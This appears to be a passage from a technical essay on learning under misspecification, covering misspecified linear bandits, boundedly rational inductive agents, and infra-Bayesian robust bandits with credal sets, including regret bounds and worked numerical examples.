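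Even without traps, an agent can keep acting on false promises. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of rewards if the agent takes an action that reduces its reward until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the promised rewards don't arrive, and it receives a new message with an apology and a larger offer. With a suitable prior, a Bayesian agent keeps complying for a substantial part of its expected lifetime. None of its hypotheses contains a trap, and each broken promise refutes the hypothesis behind it. The agent still does badly because none of its hypotheses describes an environment that sends false messages endlessly.

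## What happens when no hypothesis is true

The agent that keeps obeying false messages in Morse code has no true hypothesis on its list. Learning theorists call a problem realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and misspecified if it isn't. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, call realizability the "elephant in the room" of bandit theory. Most guarantees assume it, but it never holds exactly in practice.

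### No guide, or a false one

The agent may refute every hypothesis it started with. Suppose it knows that one arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and thinks that a second arm gives 1 with probability either 0.9 or 0.1. In fact the second arm gives 1 three times and 0 ever after. Each 1 is nine times as probable under 0.9 as under 0.1, so with a likelihood-ratio threshold of 0.01, three 1s refute 0.1. The next three 0s make the two likelihoods equal, and three more refute 0.9. After nine pulls the agent has no hypotheses left, so it can no longer use optimism to choose an arm.

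An empty list of hypotheses shows the designer that something is wrong. But a false hypothesis that underestimates the available reward can keep making correct predictions forever, giving the designer no warning. In the three-armed example, the optimist stayed on B because none of its hypotheses allowed C to give a higher reward.

Linear models can lead to this failure even if their errors are small. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives an example for LinUCB, the optimistic algorithm that uses Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' ellipsoid. The agent assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of two features. The true weights are 0.5 and −0.5, but actual rewards can differ from the weighted sum by up to 0.1. In the first 500,000 of a million rounds, the agent is offered only the arm (0.1, 0) in odd rounds and only (0, 0.1)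 in even rounds. The weighted sums for these arms are 0.05 and −0.05, but the actual rewards are −0.05 and 0.05, so the agent infers weights of −0.5 and 0.5.

In the second half, the agent chooses on every round between (2, 1), which gives a reward of 0.5, and (0, 0), which gives 0. It estimates the reward of (2, 1) as −0.5, and the exploration bonus raises the upper limit only to about −0.13. The agent therefore takes (0, 0) for 500,000 rounds and loses 250,000 units of reward. Every linear model predicts 0 for (0, 0), so these rounds give the agent no evidence against its estimate.

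Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm by widening the bonus for an arm $x$ by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s}\left|x^{\top}X^{-1}x_s\right|,$$

where $x_s$ are the arms pulled so far and $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation. This is the most that such deviations could have distorted the estimate. In the example it adds about 3, so the agent tries (2, 1). But the designer has to know $\varepsilon$.

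### What the argument needs instead of the truth

In the either-or argument, the survival of the true hypothesis matters only because it guarantees that the highest predicted return is at least the best return possible in the true environment. A false hypothesis that survives and predicts at least that much serves just as well. The hypothesis the agent acts on must then correctly predict what the agent earns, but it can be wrong about everything off the path the agent takes.

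Sunehag and Hutter's Theorem 21 is a version of this for random environments. The agent has a finite set of environments, never discards any, and always acts on the one that promises the most reward. From some time on, at least one environment in the set must promise at least as much reward as the best achievable in the true environment, though which one does can change. Every environment $\xi$ in the set must also dominate the true one, which means that for some constant $c > 0$, $\xi$ gives every history at least $c$ times its true probability. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually stays within any given margin of the best achievable.

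In betting terms, domination means that even a bettor who knows the truth can never multiply his capital by more than $1/c$ by betting against $\xi$. The predictions of $\xi$ must therefore merge with the true ones along the agent's path. Eventually every environment in the set predicts almost correctly what the agent's policy will earn, and the highest value that any of them predicts is still at least the best achievable value.

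A hypothesis can dominate the truth despite some kinds of error. If an arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, a hypothesis that assigns this payoff probability 0.5 for the first ten pulls and 0.6 afterwards dominates the truth, because a bettor can multiply his capital by at most $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. A hypothesis that assigns it 0.61 on every pull does not, because his capital grows without limit. The usual way to get domination is to take a weighted average of many environments, one of which is the truth, so the theorem relaxes realizability less than it may seem to.

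Its main advantage is that only one environment has to be optimistic. Sunehag and Hutter apply it to AIXI, Hutter's Bayesian agent, whose prior gives more weight to environments with short programs. Which programs are short depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. They suggest choosing several computers and acting on whichever of the resulting priors gives the highest expected reward. They say this reduces the problem but doesn't fully resolve it.

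Liu and colleagues' condition for linear bandits allows errors that never fade. Let $f_0(x)$ be the true mean of arm $x$, $f^*$ the highest true mean, and $f$ the best linear model. They require that

$$|f(x)-f_0(x)| \le \rho\,\bigl(f^*-f_0(x)\bigr)$$

for some $\rho$ below 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, the model can be off by 0.05 for an arm that is 0.5 worse than the best one, but it must be exact for the best arm. It therefore has the same best arm and the same promise as the truth.

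Under this condition, LinUCB's regret over $T$ rounds stays of order $\sqrt{T}$ if $\rho$ is at most of order $1/(D\sqrt{\ln T})$, where $D$ is the number of features. For ten features and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 0.03, ignoring constants. For an algorithm that eliminates arms in phases, the limit is of order $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.3. The proof shows that the model's errors cause at most a fraction of the total regret. If that fraction is a half, the total is at most twice the regret from noise alone.

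The condition is still strict. A model that is wrong by 0.001 about the best arm violates it, and an agent that hasn't found the best arm can't check it.

### The price of a slightly wrong model

A designer can more realistically hope that the model is nearly right about every arm. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this may be almost no help. In their example, the agent makes a series of left-or-right choices down a tree to one of $2^{H-1}$ end states, where $H$ is the number of levels. One end state gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The agent knows the tree but not which end state has the reward.

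Now suppose each state's features are a random vector of length 1. In many dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular. If the weights equal the features of the rewarding state, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and close to 0 for all others. A linear model is then nearly right everywhere, but the agent must find the reward before it can find the weights. Du and colleagues prove that with an error of $\delta$, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with $D\delta^2$, up to the size of the tree. If the model were exact, a number of attempts polynomial in the number of features would be enough.

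Lattimore and colleagues give a version for bandits without noise. One of a million arms pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. A linear model with about 11,000 features can approximate every arm's reward to within 0.1, but the agent still needs about 500,000 pulls on average to find the paying arm. If the linear model were exact, an optimistic agent could be disappointed at most 11,000 times. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) objects that the features in such examples are uninformative, even though they allow accurate approximation. Du and colleagues consider the same fact worrying, because almost any choice of features makes their tree hard.

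The agent can learn quickly if it accepts an arm that is worse than the best by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error and $D$ is the number of features. Lattimore and colleagues pull each arm in a small set whose features cover all directions well, then fit a linear model. The prediction for any other arm is a weighted sum of the observed rewards. Each reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, but the sizes of the weights can add up to $\sqrt{2D}$, so the errors can add up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2D}$. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, about 630 pulls are enough to find an arm within about 0.3 of the best, however many arms there are.

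With noise, their elimination algorithm has a regret over $N$ rounds of at most

$$C\left[\sqrt{DN\ln(N|\mathcal{A}|)} + \varepsilon N\sqrt{D}\,\ln N\right]$$

for some constant $C$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms. The first term, divided by $N$, goes to 0. The second amounts to a loss of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$ on every round, or 0.1 in the example, ignoring constants and the logarithm. When there are about as many arms as rounds, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. For agents that plan ahead with a discount factor $\gamma$, their bound has a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

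A richer model can therefore weaken the guarantee. Extra features usually reduce $\varepsilon$, but the guarantee improves only if $\varepsilon$ falls faster than $\sqrt{D}$ grows.

The loss need not occur if the best arm is clearly better than the rest. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* that the usual regret bound still holds, up to logarithmic factors, if the error is below about the smallest gap divided by $\sqrt{D}$. With 100 features and a gap of 0.2, this threshold is about 0.02. Efficient learning is impossible in general when the error is above the threshold.

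*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to know $\varepsilon$ in advance. Its method combines several copies of a learning algorithm, and its regret includes the same $\varepsilon\sqrt{D}$ term per round. The underlying algorithm chooses actions at random rather than optimistically, with lower probabilities for actions it predicts to be worse.

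An agent that has to certify which arms are good can't avoid the question this way. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) shows that for such tasks, a linear model is no more useful than no model if its error has no known limit. The agent can achieve low regret just by acting well, but to certify the arms it must rule out every error the model might contain.

Two results from 2026 reduce the loss from misspecification in special cases. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) studies kernel models, which can have infinitely many features and predict an arm's reward from the rewards of similar arms. Earlier bounds multiplied $\varepsilon$ by the square root of a quantity that plays the role of $D$. Under conditions on the kernel, the paper's algorithm loses only about $\varepsilon$ per round, up to logarithms.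 It divides the arms into regions and fits a separate model in each, so an error in one region can't distort predictions in another. Liu and colleagues note that a loss of order $\varepsilon$ per round is unavoidable if errors can occur anywhere.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) changes the objective to penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy. The regret bound then contains the square of the model's error, so an error of 0.01 contributes in proportion to 0.0001. This term still grows linearly with time.

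### Agents as complex as their world

All these results assume that the model is close to the truth. An agent whose environment contains other learning agents may have no such model. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategies. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. But a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it.

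For example, suppose each player considers every strategy that a computer can carry out in one second per move. To do well against all of them, Bob may need a learning method that takes longer than a second, so the strategies Alice considers don't include his. If she extends them to two-second strategies, she may need more than two seconds herself, and then the strategies Bob considers don't include hers. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a natural, general class of strategies that includes those of the players who learn using that class. Kosoy and Pathak consider it still open, despite progress with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device.

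A single agent faces a similar problem if its environment can predict it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an offer with two options. The left option pays 0.5. The right option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses left, and 0 if it chooses right. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other is worth more, so no deterministic agent can know both payoffs and choose the better one.

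The usual response to unrealizable problems is to assume nothing about the environment and try to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this usually takes too much data in reinforcement learning. They instead use hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified, expressed as credal sets.

### Hypotheses that only recommend and promise

Oesterheld and colleagues do without models. In each round, a hypothesis consists of one recommended option and a promised reward between 0 and 1. It contains no claim about the other options or how the environment works. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. They call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements.

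The agent must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward, the long-run average of $e_t - r_t$ must be at most 0.

It must also have grounds for ignoring high promises. Suppose a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds. The agent must then test it by following its recommendation in some set of rounds $M$. If $p_t$ is what the hypothesis promises in round $t$, its record after $T$ rounds is

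$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t - p_t),$$

and in the rounds where the agent ignores the higher promise, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

In the offer above, the hypothesis that recommends left and promises 0.5 delivers exactly that whenever the agent tests it, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can ignore it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5 from some round on. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also reach at least 0.5, which is possible only if it chooses left in nearly every round. This argument does not depend on what right would have paid.

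The same reasoning covers facts that are too hard to compute. If an option pays the value of a binary digit far into π, a Bayesian agent is supposed to calculate the digit. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, a hypothesis that recommends these bets and promises 0.49 on each builds up a positive record. The agent therefore learns to value the bets at about 0.5 and to prefer a guaranteed 0.6.

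Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0 and receives a small allowance every round, for example $1/(ni^2)$ in round $n$ for the $i$-th hypothesis on the list. The auction works as follows.

1. Each hypothesis bids its promise or the whole of its account, whichever is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its estimate.
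3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose the left option always gives a reward of 0.3 and the right option 0.6. The first hypothesis recommends left and promises 0.9, and the second recommends right and promises 0.6. After a few rounds the second can afford to bid the full 0.6 it promises, and it can keep doing so because it gets back what it paid. The first wins only when its account exceeds 0.6, and each win reduces its account by about 0.3 or more. Its allowance adds up to only about 9.8 over the first 10,000 rounds, so it wins about 30 times in those rounds and about 15 times in the next 990,000.

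The accounts never go below 0, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With the allowances above, the total overestimation is at most about 16 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round, even with infinitely many hypotheses. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity over time, so a hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent expects is never permanently excluded. Under a rule that deletes hypotheses, by contrast, an early run of bad luck can permanently eliminate a good one.

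These repeated tests are dangerous if an option can do irreversible harm. A hypothesis that recommends jumping off a cliff and promises a reward of 1 will eventually win an auction. The agent is also myopic. It learns which option gives the highest reward in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later rounds, so it has no reason to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

The definition also allows an agent to behave badly for any finite number of rounds. In an ordinary bandit with computable means, the agent's average reward does eventually reach that of the best arm, because some hypothesis recommends that arm and promises slightly less than its mean.

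The agent also doesn't belong to its own class of hypotheses. Suppose it covers every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within some time limit, and could itself run within that limit. One of the hypotheses would then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, because it never does what the hypothesis recommends. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent needs more time than its hypotheses only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent's exclusion from the class is less of a problem than it is for Alice and Bob, because the definition doesn't require any hypothesis to be true.

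When two such agents play a game against each other, the theory rules out little. They can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where standard learning methods end in mutual defection. But in a game where one player wins 1 if their two coins match and the other wins 1 if they don't, no fixed move guarantees more than 0, so neither player has any assurance of winning anything.

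The agent has no general regret guarantee. In the two-option offer, an agent that always chooses left has a regret of 0.5 per round, because right would have paid 1. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that low regret can be the wrong aim when rewards depend on a prediction of what the agent will choose. In one of their examples, always taking the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have paid 1. Always taking the second option has no regret, but both options then pay only 0.25.

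## Hypotheses that promise only a guaranteed minimum

The hypotheses in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction describe almost nothing, so they need not be true. Kosoy's hypotheses do describe the environment, but each describes only part of it. Each promises only the reward that the agent can count on whatever the rest of the environment is like.

### Two urns

Kosoy uses the Ellsberg paradox to introduce credal sets. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, but nobody knows how many of them are red. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value either bet on the second urn less than either bet on the first.

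No single probability explains these prices. If the probability of drawing a red ball from the second urn is $q$, a bet on red is worth $100q$ dollars and a bet on black is worth $100(1-q)$ dollars. The two values sum to 100 dollars, so they cannot both be below 50.

Both bets can be worth less than 50 dollars if a person considers a range of probabilities and values each bet at its worst. If $q$ may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the bets on red and black are each worth at least 40 dollars. The range is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. We can require the set to be closed and convex without loss of generality, because adding mixtures of distributions already in it doesn't change the lowest expected reward.

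The maximin rule chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied its axioms in 1989. Under this rule, tossing a coin can be better than any definite choice. Someone who lets a fair coin pick the colour wins with probability one half whatever the second urn contains, so the bet is worth 50 dollars again. With a single probability distribution, a coin toss never beats the best definite choice. Kosoy covers such cases by treating each way of randomising as an additional arm.

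### A credal set for each arm

In a robust bandit, a hypothesis $h$ gives each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$ of distributions over outcomes. The outcome $y$ is everything the agent observes after pulling an arm, and the reward is a known function $r(x,y)$ of the arm and the outcome. Kosoy and Pathak describe each round as follows, where $h^*$ is the true hypothesis.

1. The agent pulls an arm $x_t$.
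2. The adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$. It may take into account the arm and everything that has happened so far.
3. The agent sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives $r(x_t,y_t)$.

Write $m(x,P)$ for the mean reward of arm $x$ when its outcomes follow the distribution $P$. The guaranteed value of an arm, and the promise of the hypothesis, are

$$v_h(x) = \min_{P\in h(x)} m(x,P), \qquad V_h = \max_x v_h(x).$$

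Regret over $T$ rounds compares the agent's reward with the promise of the true hypothesis:

$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

If every credal set contains a single distribution, this is an ordinary bandit with the ordinary regret. Otherwise, the benchmark is the reward an agent could guarantee if it knew $h^*$ but not what the adversary would do. Regret can be negative because the adversary need not choose the worst distribution the hypothesis allows. Kosoy stresses that the adversary is a mathematical way to express caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify, not a real opponent.

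One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown, while the split depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split. Suppose the light on the beach road is red for 30 seconds and green for 30, so the average wait is 7.5 seconds. The light on the cinema road is red for 60 seconds and green for 30, so the average wait is 20 seconds. In the worst case everyone goes to the cinema, so the guaranteed value of these settings is based on an average wait of 20 seconds for every trip. The city can learn the total from traffic counts without modelling why people prefer the beach.

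### Obeying a hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses of this kind for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Kosoy, who developed it for AI alignment research, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP with an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow a pattern that no computer could produce. A Bayesian agent can use only distributions it can compute, so each of its hypotheses also makes predictions about the other bits, and none of them is true. The set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0 is easy to describe and contains the true one. In the full theory, the agent has a prior over such sets, and their elements are more general than distributions because they also include the reward the agent would have received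 if its observations had been different. Without that information, an agent that updates each distribution in a credal set separately may abandon the plan it judged best at the start.

A hypothesis is true as long as the distribution of every outcome lies in the credal set for the arm pulled. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a sequence in which every second bit is 0 also satisfies the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0.

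This makes realizability a much weaker assumption, and in one sense a trivial one. A hypothesis that leaves everything open is true of every environment, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The more a hypothesis leaves open, the more likely it is to be true and the less reward it guarantees, so the designer's problem becomes finding a true hypothesis with a useful guarantee, rather than just a true one.

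### Pessimism within a hypothesis, optimism between hypotheses

An optimistic agent in a robust bandit acts on the surviving hypothesis and arm that attain

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal{M}_t}\;\max_x\;\min_{P\in h(x)} m(x,P).$$

The minimum makes it pessimistic about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. The maximum over $h$ makes it optimistic about which hypothesis is true.

Take two arms and two hypotheses.

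| Hypothesis | A pays | B pays | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | anything from 0.6 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.6, from A |
| h2 | anything from 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, from B |

The optimistic agent acts on h1 and pulls A. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.7 every time. This fits h1, so the agent never changes arms. h1 could still be false, and only h2 true, if pulling B even once would have lowered A's reward to 0.3. The agent would never find this out, but it would have no regret, because h2 promises only 0.5 and the agent receives 0.7.

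Now suppose A gives a reward of 0.3. This is less than h1 allows, so a single pull refutes h1. The agent moves to h2, whose best guaranteed arm is B, and receives 0.5 on every later round. Its total regret is 0.2.

An adversary can also delay the refutation of h1, but only by giving the agent at least the reward h1 promises. If A yields 0.6 for a thousand rounds and then 0.3, the agent loses 0.2 on the round that refutes h1, but it has already received 100 more than h2 promised.

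An agent that is either pessimistic about everything or optimistic about everything would fail here. The pessimistic agent values A at 0.2, the least that either hypothesis allows, so it pulls B forever and learns nothing about A. The optimistic agent values A at 1, the most that either hypothesis allows. If A pays 0.3 on every round, this agent refutes h1 but never h2, under which the next payment could still be 1. It keeps pulling A and loses 0.2 a round. A promise of the best case within a credal set has the same defect as Ortner's unreachable state, because disappointing results can't refute it.

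Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, Sunehag and Hutter's starts from a set of distributions, but it takes the best case over the set instead of the worst. If the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 40 and 60 per cent, it accepts both a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.1 on tails and the reverse bet. A maximin agent rejects both, because the worst-case expected value of each is −0.26. Sunehag and Hutter note that swapping acceptance and rejection in their axioms turns the optimist into the pessimist. They consider caution suitable for passive prediction, but argue that an agent that learns by acting has to take risks to gain experience. In a robust bandit, the agent can use both rules. It can take the best case over the hypotheses, because the true one is a fixed fact it can discover, and the worst case over the adversary's choices, because they are not fixed.

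The either-or argument needs less from a hypothesis than before. An ordinary hypothesis that survives must correctly predict what the agent earns. Here the hypothesis $h$ that the agent acts on must only not overestimate it:

$$\text{reward} \;\ge\; V_h \;\ge\; V_{h^*}.$$

If the first inequality fails, the observations count against $h$. The second holds because the agent chose $h$ over $h^*$.

When rewards are random, one low payment doesn't refute a hypothesis that guarantees a minimum expected reward, but the agent can bet against it. Let h1 now require only that A's expected reward is at least 0.6 on every round. If the agent's betting capital is multiplied by $1.6 - r$ after each reward $r$, the agent cannot expect to gain while h1 is true, whichever distributions the adversary picks. If A instead pays 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, the capital reaches 100 times its starting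 value after about 26 pulls.

### Each broken promise removes a dimension

If the list of hypotheses is finite, an optimistic agent can be disappointed only a limited number of times. Kosoy has a short proof that linear structure can also limit disappointments for an infinite class of hypotheses, in a model without randomness where the adversary picks the outcome directly.

The hypotheses are vectors in a space of dimension $D$. For every arm $a$ and outcome $o$ there is a known linear map $T_{a,o}$, and hypothesis $h$ allows outcome $o$ after arm $a$ exactly when $T_{a,o}h = 0$. Each hypothesis allows at least one outcome for every arm, and its promise is

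$$V(h) = \max_a\;\min_{o:\,T_{a,o}h=0} r(a,o).$$

Let $G_n$ be the set of hypotheses surviving at round $n$. The agent picks the $h_n$ in $G_n$ with the highest promise, pulls the arm $a_n$ that attains it, and observes an outcome $o_n$ with reward $r_n$. A mistake is a round on which $r_n$ is below $V(h^*)$, the promise of the true hypothesis $h^*$. Since $h^*$ allows every outcome that occurs, it is always in $G_n$, so $V(h_n)\ge V(h^*)$.

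If $r_n \ge V(h_n)$, then $r_n \ge V(h^*)$ as well, and the round is not a mistake.

If $r_n < V(h_n)$, then $h_n$ does not allow $o_n$. Otherwise the minimum that defines $V(h_n)$ would include $o_n$, and $V(h_n)$ could not exceed $r_n$. So $T_{a_n,o_n}h_n \neq 0$. The hypotheses that survive this round, $G_{n+1}$, are those in $G_n$ that $T_{a_n,o_n}$ maps to zero. It also maps all their linear combinations to zero, so $h_n$ is in the span of $G_n$ but not in the span of $G_{n+1}$. The dimension of the span therefore falls by at least 1.

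The dimension starts at no more than $D$ and cannot fall below 0, so the agent makes at most $D$ mistakes. If $h^*$ is not the zero vector, the dimension of the span never falls below 1, so the limit is $D-1$.

For example, suppose each arm has ten known features, and pulling it produces two payments between 0 and 1. The agent sees both but keeps only the first. The two payments add up to a weighted sum of the arm's features, with unknown weights, and the adversary decides how to divide the total. If the total for some arm is 1.4, the first payment is at least 0.4, because the second cannot exceed 1. A hypothesis consists of the ten weights and a constant 1 that multiplies the observed total, so $D$ is 11 and the agent makes at most ten mistakes. An optimist in a noise-free linear bandit with ten features has the same limit. But here an arm can pay 0.4 on one round and 1 on the next, and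 the adversary can choose each payment in response to everything the agent has done.

The proof relies on the hypotheses being equations, but "A yields at least 0.6" is an inequality. In a companion model of Kosoy's, learning inequalities takes a number of rounds exponential in the dimension.

### A weaker standard than the best arm

Adversarial bandits are an older setting without fixed reward distributions. Regret there compares the agent with the single arm that would have earned the most, given the rewards the adversary set on each round. This standard is stricter than the one for robust bandits, because the arm with the highest guaranteed value under $h^*$ has an expected reward of at least $V_{h^*}$ on every round, so over $N$ rounds the best single arm would have an expected total of at least $N\,V_{h^*}$. An algorithm with low adversarial regret therefore also has low regret in a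 robust bandit. For a limited number of arms, Kosoy points to existing adversarial bandit algorithms, whose regret grows as $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|N}$ for $|\mathcal{A}|$ arms.

The weaker standard does not count missed rewards above the guaranteed minimum, as the two-arm example shows. If A gives a reward of 0.3 once and would give 0.9 from then on, the optimist moves to B and stays there. Its total regret against h2 is 0.2, because h2 never guaranteed the 0.9, but it gets 0.4 less than the best single arm on every later round. An adversarial-bandit algorithm would keep trying A occasionally and discover the improvement.

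Kosoy accepts the weaker standard because the stricter one often can't be met when there are many arms. Adversarial linear bandits can have infinitely many arms, but only if the reward on each round is a linear function of the arm. In the traffic example, the rewards may not be linear, because drivers may change their route abruptly when a red light lasts longer than some threshold. In a robust bandit, only the set of possible distributions has to change with the arm in a regular way. For problems with states, Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision processes in which regret against the best action must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

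### Does the agent plan only for the worst case?

A natural objection is that an agent that prepares for the worst can never do anything useful. It might have a stroke seconds after any action, and a plan that assumes it will would not help it in ordinary life.

Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis may put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. In the long run, it is therefore pessimistic only about what it cannot learn through any of its hypotheses.

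Appel and Kosoy make this reply precise. If an agent has low regret for every hypothesis in its class, its average reward is close to or above the highest minimum promised by any true hypothesis in the class. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.7, and the class also contains the hypothesis that A gives at least 0.65. That hypothesis is true, so the agent must earn about 0.65 or more on average, even though h2, which promises only 0.5, is also true. The class can also include ordinary probabilistic hypotheses, which are credal sets with one member, so an agent that uses credal sets can still learn exact regularities where they exist.

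The reply works only in situations that the agent's hypotheses cover. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. The rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. In its hypotheses an evil deity controls the world, and none of them explains this much good luck, so the agent has no plan for the situation and touches the stove to celebrate.

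A small example shows why a regret bound permits this. Suppose each day gives a reward of 1 or 0 whatever the agent does, and touching the stove reduces the reward by 0.1. Each hypothesis sets limits on the probability of a good day. One policy touches the stove for as long as good and bad days strictly alternate. If a hypothesis keeps the probability of a bad day below some number less than 1, a long alternation is very unlikely, so the policy loses almost no reward under it. If a hypothesis allows bad days with certainty, its guaranteed minimum is 0, and the policy averages 0.4 during an alternation. The policy therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, even though it touches the stove every day if the days alternate forever.

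An agent that always takes the best guaranteed action under its current hypothesis would not touch the stove, because touching it is 0.1 worse under each hypothesis. The guarantee is weak because it covers every policy with low regret, including foolish ones.

Richer hypotheses reduce the problem even if they don't describe the world exactly. Suppose a day is good if its number is divisible by a square larger than 1, as 4, 8, 9 and 12 are. About 39 per cent of days are good, but no hypothesis with finitely many states predicts exactly which. The simple hypothesis "every fourth day and every ninth day is good" is true in this world, and it guarantees that at least one third of days are good. An agent that touched the stove every day would average about 0.29, below the guaranteed 0.33, so a low-regret agent with this hypothesis cannot keep touching it every day.

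It is unclear how to choose hypotheses that account for enough of the good luck an agent may meet. One proposal is to add hypotheses under which everything unrelated to the stove causes at most a certain average loss. If the average is taken over a fixed period, longer and longer runs of bad days will eventually refute the hypothesis, whatever the period. Averaging over the agent's whole life would make the hypotheses depend on its discount factor, and the agent could then lose too much by testing some of them. For instance, under one hypothesis the stove might burn for half the agent's lifetime and then turn things to gold. The deceptive messages in Morse code also remain a threat, because with an unfortunate prior even the best infra-Bayesian policy may keep obeying them.

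### Experiments with a maximin agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. It stores only the corners of its set of beliefs, which are enough to compute a minimum. They first tested it with a single Bayesian prior on four two-armed bandits, where its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

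They then tested it on two arms whose probabilities of paying 1 could change on every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it loses 0.3 a round compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent that was certain of 0.7 and 0.4 would pull arm 1, and would lose 0.5 a round if they were 0.3 and 0.8. This comparison favors the infra-Bayesian agent because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose arm 2. They also say that the infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here. It stays with arm 2 however often arm 1 pays more, because its one hypothesis allows arm 1 to get worse at any time. Adding a hypothesis under which arm 1 pays at least 0.6 on average would give an optimist a reason to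 try arm 1.

In another experiment, the agent did learn. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. Some worlds were safe, but in risky worlds the better arm also had a small chance of paying −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over which arm was better but none over whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had priors over both. The table shows the results for agents that always took the action with the highest current value. Regret is measured against the best policy for the actual world.

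| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Posterior sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

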